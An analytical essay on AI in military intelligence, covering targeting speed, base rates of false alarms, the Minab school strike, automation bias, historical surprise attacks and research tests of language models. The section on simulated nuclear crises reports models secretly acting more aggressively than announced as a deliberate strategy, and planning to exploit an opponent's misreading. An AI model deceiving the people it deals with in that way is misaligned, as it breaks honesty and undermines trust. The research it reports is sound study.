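The number of strikes per day depends on much besides sorting data. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In 1991 coalition aircraft made roughly 35,000 strikes in 43 days, or about 800 a day, without any AI. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 1991 figure counts strikes, many of them repeated on the same airfields and divisions, while the 2026 figure counts targets. Both are also limited by the number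 of aircraft and bombs available.

Much of the first day's target list was also old. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that American staff had compiled such targets over decades. Maven probably contributed more by quickly matching 1,000 known targets to weapons than by finding them.

CSIS also cites an estimate by an unnamed official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery that language models make targeting another five times faster. A single estimate is weak evidence for so large a gain, and the official did not say how the gain was measured.

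The best figure concerns defence. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers 100 to 150 miles in 20 to 30 minutes, and about a quarter of a mile in three seconds. A half-hour-old warning is often useless to the crew, and a false one usually leads only to a detour, so faster sorting is a clear gain for these warnings even if the software makes some mistakes.

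### How many of the alarms are real

Accuracy is much harder to establish than speed. Officers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven identified a tank correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate could fall below 30 per cent in snow. The Pentagon has since updated the software many times, so these figures are out of date. It has apparently not published newer ones, even though it has used Maven in a major war since then.

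Even with a current figure of that kind, a commander would also need to know the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects examined. A detector can miss real targets or flag things that are not targets, and these false alarms matter more when the base rate is low.

Suppose a region contains 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A very good detector flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everything else. It finds 95 launchers. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900 vehicles, which is 999 false alarms. Of the 1,094 vehicles on the officer's screen, only 95 are launchers, or about 9 per cent. In general,

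share of alarms that are real = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate (here 0.001), h is the share of real targets the detector flags (0.95) and f is the share of other objects it flags (0.01).

An officer who spent 45 seconds on each alarm would need almost 14 hours to go through them all. Twenty officers could do it in about 41 minutes. But by then a launcher that covers five miles in ten minutes could be about 20 miles away, and the officers wouldn't know where unless something had kept watching it.

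A second look helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose a different but equally accurate sensor examines the 1,094 flagged vehicles. It confirms about 90 of the 95 launchers and repeats only about 10 of the 999 mistakes, so about 90 per cent of the vehicles still flagged are launchers. This is the best argument for combining many sources on one screen, as Maven does.

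If the enemy adds 300 decoys that each sensor flags as readily as real launchers, both sensors would flag about 271 of them. Only about 24 per cent of the objects flagged by both would then be real launchers.

Ordinary objects can cause the same trouble by accident, because a fuel truck that looks like a launcher from one angle may also look like one from another. Suppose half of the false alarms are vehicles that always fool both sensors. About 505 false alarms then remain after the second look, and only 15 per cent of the vehicles still flagged are launchers. Running a second program on the same photograph is especially likely to repeat the first one's errors.

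| What the staff do | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at 100,000 vehicles | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| One look at 10,000 vehicles that include every launcher | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Two independent looks at 100,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two looks, with half of the false alarms repeating | 90 | 505 | 15% |
| Two independent looks, with 300 decoys added | 90 | 281 | 24% |

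The table also includes a remedy that doesn't require a better detector. If analysts already know which tenth of the vehicles to examine, perhaps because launchers need certain roads or come from certain depots, half of the alarms are real after a single look. Knowing the enemy's habits therefore helps a great deal, but analysts can't get that knowledge from the images.

All of these rates are invented, and real ones vary with weather, terrain and target. A mediocre detector does well along a front line, where the base rate is high because most vehicles are military, but poorly in a city, where most are civilian.

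### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. As of late November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, so explanations of the strike come mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting their own offices.

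Accounts of the school strike agree that the data were old. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had been inside the base until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website, but American records still listed the building as part of the base.

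An intelligence analyst in the American government noticed the change in 2019, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), which summarized American reports. By then commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The analyst recorded the change in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The United States had therefore seen the school and understood what it was, but failed to sort the information so that it reached the people choosing targets.

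Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the mistake. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. Analysts had put the compound on a list years earlier, and reviewers who checked it shortly before the strike had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new images with old ones. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have prevented it. That is plausible, but someone would have had to assign AI to do those checks.

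Later reports blamed the use of Maven more directly. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a July CNN report, whose sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's software for developing targets displayed such alerts. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, interviewed by Bloomberg in September, listed overreliance on Palantir's software among the preventable failures. Some staff at the regional command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

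These accounts seem to conflict, because staff can hardly have both ignored alerts and relied on Maven for alerts that never came. They may concern different programs or different groups of people. If both are true, the staff who fed the list assumed that someone would check it later, and those who used it assumed that the software had already done so.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran the same regional command, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Both can be true, but neither settles much, because if the site was recorded as a naval base, the program that recommended it and the officer who approved it were both repeating an old error in the record.

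Militaries could make this mistake without AI, so Minab doesn't show that AI creates such errors. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have protected the embassy still held its old address. An intelligence officer telephoned colleagues to raise doubts, but the bombing went ahead.

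Staff now approve more targets in a day, so they have more chances to repeat an error. If one record in a thousand is badly out of date, a campaign against 13,000 targets will include about 13 of them, and officers working faster have less time to catch each one. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". He thinks the bigger danger is that nobody assesses the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent harm to civilians, so companies don't build them. A program that compares each target's file with the latest image and a map of schools would be fairly ordinary software, and it could use the speed of AI to look for reasons not to strike.

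### Language models and conflicting reports

Language models might be good at checking records against one another, since they read quickly and don't tire. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models perform when reports are incomplete or wrong. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised, and asked nine models for a plan of action. Each plan received a score between 0 and 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops.

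The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with complete information. When Li and colleagues deleted sentences from the scenarios, its score fell to 0.82 with 20 per cent of the information missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. When they instead replaced 40 per cent of the facts with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources, the score fell further than it had when the same share was missing, to 0.48.

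The way the models failed is more worrying than their scores. When much of the context was missing, they seldom became cautious or asked for more information. If they had troop numbers but no details about terrain and civilians, they often just compared the numbers. Given two incompatible reports, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. A commander reading such a plan can't tell that it rests on a guess. However, Li and colleagues base these findings on reading the outputs and do not count how often the failures occurred.

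The test is probably harsher than real staff work. Replacing a fact removes the true version, so no reader could recover all of the original picture. Li and colleagues did not test officers on the same scenarios, and officers' plans would surely have got worse too. The models had to answer in one go, whereas a staff can send a drone to look again. Three of the nine models tested also did the scoring, although Li and colleagues checked their legal verdicts against human experts on 27 scenarios and found close agreement.

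The models date from the beginning of 2026. Asking them to reason at length before answering did little to improve their plans, raising scores by only 0.02 on average. Their makers have since released stronger models, which may or may not have the same weakness.

The small models ran on a single laptop, as software at the front may have to when jamming cuts the connection to a data centre. The weakest of them scored 0.17 with complete information and 0.06 when 40 per cent of the information was contradictory. A unit that lost its connection would have to rely on a weaker model just when its information is likely to be worst.

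### Trusting the machine too much

People could make up for many of these weaknesses by checking what the software tells them, but psychologists have found that they often don't, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch the gauges of a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid responded 97 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended something wrong, most students followed it, though the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right.

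Trust in AI also depends on how much people know about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too suspicious of it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Neither experiment tested officers who use such systems every day. They may know a program's faults better than students do, but they also work under more pressure and may have approved hundreds of good recommendations before they see a bad one.

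In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery of Patriots, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later Patriots destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the system had been working largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

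The Board also pointed to the base rate. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each missile, even a tiny rate of misidentification was dangerous. The designers had built the Patriot for a war with heavy missile attacks, in which hesitating would have been the greater risk.

Some mistakes involving machines have causes other than overtrust. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members believed it was diving towards them. O'Connor notes that the investigations blamed overwhelmed people. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists the 2021 Kabul drone strike as a case of automated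 misidentification, but the Air Force's investigation blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Software that flagged evidence against the crew's first impression might have helped in both cases.

An army could test how well its staff resist bad advice by planting known errors in an exercise, such as a school with an outdated label, and counting how many the staff catch at 30 targets an hour and at 80. The 18th Airborne Corps has regularly held exercises with Maven for years, so it already has the setting for such a test.

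## Whether a clear picture shows what the enemy means to do

By late 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's top-priority diplomatic messages and some messages from its agents in American ports. The Navy tracked patterns in Japanese military radio traffic. The embassy in Tokyo provided good political analysis, British intelligence added more information, and American newspaper correspondents in Japan reported events accurately. On 7 December Japanese aircraft attacked the Pacific fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans. The attack still surprised the government.

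In her 1962 study *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. But the picture lacked the date of the attack, the list of targets, and a correct estimate of how desperate and daring Japan's leaders were. The forecast's next step, understanding, has to supply that estimate, which no photograph of the fleet would have contained.

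### Signals and noise

A signal, in Wohlstetter's sense, is a clue to what the enemy will do. Noise is everything that competes with it for attention, including useless facts, clues that point elsewhere and the enemy's deceptions. In 1941 some clues pointed to a Japanese advance southward and others to an attack on Siberia. Officers in Hawaii were mostly worried about sabotage, and earlier alerts had come to nothing. Several agencies each held part of the evidence, and secrecy kept some of them from sharing it.

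Americans saw some of the signals of Japan's attacks in 1941 but gave them the wrong meaning. RAND's short tribute *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) leaves out this half of Wohlstetter's theory when it says that Americans failed to see the signals amid the noise. News of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the Philippines. According to Watts, American commanders there believed that Japan's Zero fighter could not fly that far from Formosa (now Taiwan), and that Japan's large carriers were all at Hawaii. The carriers were at Hawaii, but the Zero did have the range, so a nearly perfect warning did the commanders little good.

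To judge how strongly a clue points to an attack, an analyst can estimate how likely the clue would be if an attack were coming and divide that by how likely it would be otherwise. Multiplying the old odds of an attack by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If the odds are 1 to 50, and troops are three times as likely to move to the border before an attack as at other times, seeing them move raises the odds to 3 to 50. A photograph with ten times the detail does not change the odds unless it shows something that an army does before an attack and rarely does before an exercise.

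### Why students of surprise call it intractable

Watts found that surprise attacks kept happening after 1941, despite enormous efforts to prevent them. When Egypt and Syria jointly attacked Israel in October 1973, Israel's leaders had seen the armies gathering, but the day before the attack none of them thought war was imminent. American analysts, who by then had satellites, were just as surprised. In 1990 Kuwait's ruler and senior diplomats saw secret American photographs of Iraqi forces massing on their border. The day before the invasion they still thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing and that they could buy him off, as Kuwait had done with Iraq since 1961.

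Richard Betts, Avi Shlaim and Ephraim Kam, who studied such cases after Wohlstetter, agreed with her that nobody can eliminate the problem. Watts gives their reasons. Direct evidence of intentions is usually missing, the indirect evidence fits more than one explanation, and the attacker can change its mind. People also hold on to a theory of the enemy after the evidence contradicts it, and a wrong theory distorts later analysis because it determines where the analysts look next.

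Watts compares the difficulty of preventing surprise to that of finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, a problem that can overwhelm any computer. The comparison probably makes prediction sound too easy. A shortest route exists whether or not anyone finds it, but an enemy who can still call off an attack may not yet have decided whether to go ahead, in which case more computing power could not reveal the decision.

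The historical record also exaggerates how often warning fails. If a defender reads the signs correctly and mobilises, the attacker may give up, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. Israel mobilised in May 1973 and no attack came. Watts notes that historians now think the Arab governments had changed their minds at the last moment, and that the apparent false alarm made Israel's analysts harder to convince in October.

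Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, think that more formal reasoning might have helped even at Pearl Harbor. They applied likelihood calculations to the Japanese fleet's radio silence and found that it carried a good deal of information, which Americans misread at the time. A fleet is more likely to go silent when it is hiding. They add that even a small chance of an attack could justify precautions because the damage would be so great. But they already knew that this silence mattered, while an analyst in 1941 had to pick it out of everything else.

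The best evidence that analysts can sometimes read intentions comes from early 2022. Weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, American and British officials said publicly that an invasion was likely. Commercial satellite images showed Russia's troops. French intelligence saw them too, but General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that his analysts had thought Russia stood to lose too much by invading. The Americans reportedly also had sources on the Kremlin's plans. But they expected Kyiv to fall within days, so they judged Russia's intentions much better than they predicted the outcome.

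### Iraq's missing weapons, 2002 to 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion more than a thousand people searched the country for them and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

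Much of the evidence was real. Satellites photographed tanker trucks at ammunition depots, and analysts took them as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, though ordinary depots used similar trucks. Analysts also noticed more activity at suspicious sites during 2002, but the commission pointed out that satellites had begun to photograph those sites more often, so part of the increase came from the extra photographs. An army that flies ten times as many drones over a town will also record far more suspicious behaviour, even if nobody there has changed what they do.

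Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Nearly all the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence was questioning him, and Americans had barely met him. His story produced about a hundred reports. Software that traced each report to its origin could have shown analysts that they all came from one man, and current language models could probably do much of that tracing.

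A recording that Secretary of State Colin Powell played to the UN Security Council in February 2003 would have been much harder for software to interpret. In it, one Iraqi officer told another to remove the expression "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Powell took this for concealment. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who later studied captured Iraqi documents for the American military, concluded that such orders were meant to satisfy the inspectors by clearing out leftovers of a programme that no longer existed. Because the words fit both explanations, an analyst needed to know already whether Iraq had the weapons to interpret them correctly.

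The agencies had reason to be suspicious. In 1991 coalition planners had known of fewer than half of Iraq's nuclear sites. According to Watts, nobody outside Saddam's circle knew Iraq had prepared to use biological weapons in that war until some of his closest associates defected in 1995. If everyone involved had died without talking and the documents had burned, nobody else would ever have known. When UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no stockpiles in some 700 inspections, many officials took this as proof of how well Iraq hid things. If Iraq hid things that well, inspectors were as likely to find an empty warehouse as a full one, so finding more empty ones could not refute the officials' theory.

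Saddam also behaved as if he had something to hide, partly because he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure, thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. That seems fair, and it sets a realistic standard for AI, which could do a great deal of good by lowering a commander's confidence from 95 per cent to 60.

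### The questions that went unanswered in Afghanistan

Unlike the analysts who gave the wrong answer in Iraq, American intelligence in Afghanistan largely studied the wrong question. Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor (2010) wrote in *Fixing Intel* that the intelligence effort had devoted the overwhelming majority of its collection and analysis to insurgent groups, and so could not answer basic questions about the country or the people the allied forces were trying to protect and win over. The criticism is more credible because Major General Michael Flynn was the senior American intelligence officer in the country and ran the work he was criticising.

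The coalition had drones, intercepted calls, informers and files on thousands of suspected fighters, but commanders needed to know who owned the land, whom villagers took their disputes to, and why one valley cooperated while the next fought. CBS News' *U.S. Intel in Afghanistan like "Fortune Telling"* quotes Flynn and colleagues as saying that analysts "can do little but shrug" when senior leaders ask for this knowledge. They judged that, after eight years of war, American intelligence was "only marginally relevant to the overall strategy".

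Soldiers on patrol, aid officials and officers who met village elders had learned a lot, including some of the answers. INFORMS (2010), a society of specialists in the mathematics of decisions, highlighted Flynn and colleagues' finding that information was easiest to get in one place and most needed in another, with delays and poor sharing in between. They proposed sending analysts out to the districts to collect it in person, much as a journalist would. The Pentagon did not contest the diagnosis. In an account published by CENTCOM, the command responsible for the region, the defense secretary's spokesman praised the critique as candid, though the secretary had not yet read it.

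Current AI could help a lot with this. Language models can read every patrol report and the notes from every meeting with elders, in several languages, and answer a general's question about landownership in minutes. They would have been far more useful to Flynn than another drone. But they can only read what somebody wrote down. Watts distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can enter in a database, from tacit knowledge, which they use but can't spell out. A sergeant who has walked through a village forty times may sense that something is wrong without being able to explain why in a report.

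Someone must also decide what to ask. For eight years commanders and analysts concentrated on finding insurgents, and a model given the same priorities would find them faster.

### Eight hours of video over Kabul

The drone crews who followed Zemari Ahmadi's white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul, through the city on 29 August 2021 were looking for a bomber. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said later that they had more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, and that a white Corolla kept appearing in them.

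Ahmadi's passengers were his colleagues, and the containers he loaded very probably held water, as *The New York Times* found by interviewing his coworkers and checking security footage. A bomber might also pick up associates and load containers, so each of these actions was about as likely whether or not Ahmadi was a bomber. Watching him do such things for a day should not have changed the analysts' estimate of whether he was one.

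Small errors in judging each clue compound quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the odds that this Corolla carried a bomb were 1 to 1,000 at the start of the day. The analysts then see ten ordinary actions and treat each as twice as likely for a bomber as for anyone else. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes a bomb seem slightly more likely than not. Each additional hour of clear video gives the analysts more actions to misjudge, so a crew with a long, sharp, continuous view could end up more wrong than one that glimpsed the car once.

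The strike then seemed to confirm the theory. Officials reported a second explosion, which suggested the car had carried explosives. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon later decided that a propane tank had probably caused the blast. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, although it was easy to miss. He recommended assigning someone in the room to argue against the crew's theory.

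Software might do that job well. It would not have lived through the airport bombing, and it could have looked up the office Ahmadi visited and found that it belonged to an American charity. But if it had been given the same 60 reports about a white Corolla and asked to find the car, it could have made the same mistake sooner.

### The fence around Gaza

On 7 October 2023 several thousand fighters led by Hamas crossed from Gaza into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. Israel had finished a new barrier around Gaza less than two years earlier. It cost more than a billion dollars and had cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely controlled machine guns. Hamas flew small drones to the barrier's towers and dropped explosives on the cameras, communications equipment and guns. Gunmen then broke through the fence in dozens of places.

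This was partly a failure to see, but the more serious failure was dismissing earlier evidence of the plan. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack. The document, codenamed Jericho Wall, described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns, and gunmen arriving on paragliders, on motorcycles and on foot. Officers judged it an aspiration that Hamas could not carry out. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but thought the scenario imaginary. Young soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported fighters practising on mock fences.

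The night before the attack, the Israelis noticed that dozens of Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed it in the early hours and decided it was most likely another exercise. Most of them believed that Hamas was deterred, cared mainly about governing Gaza, and wanted the work permits and money that came with calm. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, blamed this belief. The economist Thomas Schelling had written sixty years earlier, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, that "the danger is in a poverty of expectations".

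It isn't clear that more data or faster sorting would have saved the Israelis. They had the plan, and a person had already matched the exercise to it, a kind of comparison that language models do well. A model that made the same match would have sent its warning to the same colonel. Russia, too, had months of warnings before Ukraine's attack into Kursk.

But the warning is easier to recognise in hindsight. Israeli analysts read many hostile plans that nobody carries out, and Hamas had trained for raids before. An army that mobilised for each of these would exhaust itself and soon stop believing its own alarms, as the Americans did in Hawaii. Few human analysts can offer a record of their past warnings, with the probability they gave each one and what happened next. A model that kept such a record would let commanders judge how seriously to take a new warning.

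### Models that forecast a war as it unfolded

The Iran war gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether language models can estimate intentions. A model asked about the Gulf War may remember how it ended, but the Iran war began on 28 February 2026, after the models then in use had been trained. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), by a different team from the one behind WARBENCH, covers 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each moment, the researchers gave five models the news articles published until then, up to a limit of about 120,000 tokens (word fragments). They asked 42 questions in all about the probability of particular developments, such as an Iranian attempt to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

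The score for each question was one minus the gap between the model's probability and what happened. A model that gave an event an 80 per cent chance scored 0.8 if the event occurred and 0.2 if it did not. The five models averaged 0.72, while answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.50.

The models did best on economics, where they scored 0.79, and reached 0.85 on the effects of Qatar halting its gas production. They averaged 0.67 on political signals from Iran and on whether the war would spread to other countries. They did worst on 3 March, after nine countries had become involved, when Li and colleagues asked whether more countries would join, whether several would send in ground troops, and whether Iran would step up its support for the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. The average fell to 0.55, and two of the five models did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent throughout.

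The models differed, as people do, in what they treated as a signal. On the eve of the war, GPT-5.4 gave weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva and treated the American build-up mainly as pressure. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's analysis, the force was by then too large for President Trump to withdraw without losing face. On whether Britain would join the war, loud demands from opposition politicians for it to do so influenced Gemini 3.1 Flash's answer. Two other models took into account that Britain had no warships left in the Gulf and had declined to join the first strikes.

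Before the bombing, all five predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. After it began, Gemini predicted that the decisive phase would last two to four weeks, and Claude predicted a ceasefire framework within two to eight weeks. A ceasefire was in place by 11 April, six weeks after the first strikes, so Claude's estimate was correct, but its range was too wide to be of much use to a planner.

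These results are encouraging for models that had only newspapers to go on, but it's hard to say how encouraging, because no human forecasters answered the same questions. Some questions were also easy, such as whether attacks on tankers might unsettle the price of oil. Li and colleagues counted anything that had not happened by the time of writing as a no, and they warn against treating the scores as a ranking of the models. The makers have released stronger models since. The gap between the scores on economics and on intentions is still informative, because the same models read the same articles for both. A gas shortage follows fairly predictably from the closure of a plant, but whether a new Iranian leader will negotiate depends on a person who may not have decided.

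### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models take part in a conflict, whereas the Iran test had them watch a war from outside. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne's scale of actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 points.

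Payne added fog through accidents. Now and then the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. These accidents happened in 86 per cent of the matches. The player knew the action was a mistake, but the opponent saw only the action and could not tell whether it was deliberate. In some transcripts the player that had the accident noticed that the other side might now think it reckless, and planned to exploit that. Better surveillance would not have helped, because the opponent had already seen exactly what happened.

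The models forecast fairly well when a crisis had no deadline. Claude's predictions missed the opponent's move by 85 points on average, and GPT-5.2's by 97. They did much worse when a deadline approached and the losing side had little reason to hold back. In one match Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of threatening without acting might conceal a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne concludes that identifying the danger did not reliably lead to a correct forecast, which is close to what happened in Manila in 1941.

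The models also tended to assume that opponents reasoned as they did. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, and its private reasoning shows that this was a strategy. GPT-5.2, which usually did what it said, attributed the mismatch to poor self-control. American officials in 1941 made a similar error when they judged an attack on Hawaii by the risks they themselves would have taken.

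Simulated leaders with invented territories differ greatly from real governments, and 21 matches is a small sample. All the opponents were language models, so the matches show how well these models read one another, not how well a model would read Russia's president or the leaders of Hamas. Payne suggests comparing the models' reasoning with known patterns in human crises before anyone relies on it.

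### Cheap prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, explain in economic terms what AI changes here. They divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, lists as data about the situation, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in what is unknown from what is known, and judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Machine learning has made prediction much easier. This raises the value of good data and clear judgement because they are used alongside prediction, just as a fall in the price of printers raises demand for ink.

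Companies often have both plentiful data and a clear goal. An online shop has millions of similar past sales and knows it wants profit. In war, data are scarce and the enemy is corrupting them, and allies, ministers and generals may disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated organizations, with continuing uncertainty and arguments about what to do, and enemies to target each other's data and judgement. This is nearly the opposite of the quick, decisive wars in the forecast.

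A worked example shows why a better prediction may not settle a decision. Suppose software gives the probability p that a building is an enemy headquarters, and otherwise it is full of civilians. Let b be the value of destroying a headquarters and c the harm of hitting the civilians, in the same units. A strike is worth making only if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c).

A commander who thinks the civilian harm is 5 times as bad as the headquarters is valuable will strike once the probability that the target is a headquarters passes 5/6, or about 83 per cent. One who thinks it 20 times as bad needs 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If the software's estimate is 90 per cent, the first will strike and the second won't. Satellite images can't supply the figures of 5 and 20, which come from law, politics and conscience.

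Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft a campaign plan, and the line between prediction and judgement has since blurred. The failures described above also involved both. American analysts in 2002 and Israeli officers in 2023 predicted wrongly, and better forecasts would have helped them. The argument is strongest in explaining why better forecasts would not have been enough, since someone would still have had to decide how much it was worth to protect against a 10 per cent risk.

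Gerras and Hill (2025), writing for the US Army War College, argue that military AI is about to make better decisions than even the most experienced commanders, and that the United States should redirect its research accordingly. The models' progress since 2022 makes this more plausible. But neither Li's questions nor Payne's crises compared a model with a commander, and even among generals experience of war is scarce, so it would be hard to set a standard for the comparison.

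Others worry more about how AI affects the people who use it. Guthrie, in an article for the Australian Army, fears that staff officers who approve a machine's answers all day will stop working problems out for themselves. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, apply this to what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to take in a confused situation at a glance. They think it grows with practice and fades without it. They also warn that people who all use the same models will lose the variety of views that lets someone notice what the models miss. They argue from theory, without measurements, but the analyst who warned about Hamas's exercise shows why people who notice such things matter. An army could reduce the danger by consulting models from several makers and paying attention when the models disagree.

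M. L. R. Smith, a professor of strategy in Canberra, asked in Military Strategy Magazine in December 2026 whether strategic judgement can remain exclusively human. He describes strategy as working out how to reach political goals with the means available, against an opponent and under uncertainty, and says nothing in this requires the reasoner to be a person. He separates judgement from intelligence, by which he means the ability to gather, organise and reason from information. He thinks judgement matters more as that kind of intelligence becomes abundant. If machines acquire judgement as well, he sees further questions about dependence, authority and responsibility.

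In the example of the building, a model could study a commander's past decisions and predict, perhaps very accurately, whether she would use 5 or 20. But she could still change her mind, as the enemy could.

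## Whether knowing more wins wars

Air combat provides the best evidence that the better-informed side wins. It is also the easiest kind of fighting to study, which is partly why Watts chose it. A fight involves a handful of aircraft, lasts a few minutes and has a clear result, and the American services have recorded thousands of practice fights on instrumented ranges and in simulators.

Second World War pilots believed that most of their victims never saw them. Erich Hartmann, a German who shot down 352 aircraft, was sure this was true of 80 per cent of his victims. Better data came from Vietnam, where between April 1965 and January 1973 American aircrews fought more than 280 engagements in which at least one side lost an aircraft. Analysts reconstructed 112 of the later ones in detail. Of the aircrews on both sides who lost their aircraft, 81 per cent either did not know they were under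 attack or learned of it too late to do anything.

That figure covers only crews that lost their aircraft, so it can't show how much awareness affected a crew's chances. Suppose 200 crews came under attack and 100 lost their aircraft, including 81 that were unaware of the attack. If 100 of the 200 had been unaware, 81 per cent of the unaware crews lost their aircraft, compared with 19 per cent of the others, so awareness made a large difference. If 162 had been unaware, half of each group lost their aircraft and awareness made no difference. The reconstructions left out fights in which no aircraft was lost, so they can't rule out the second case.

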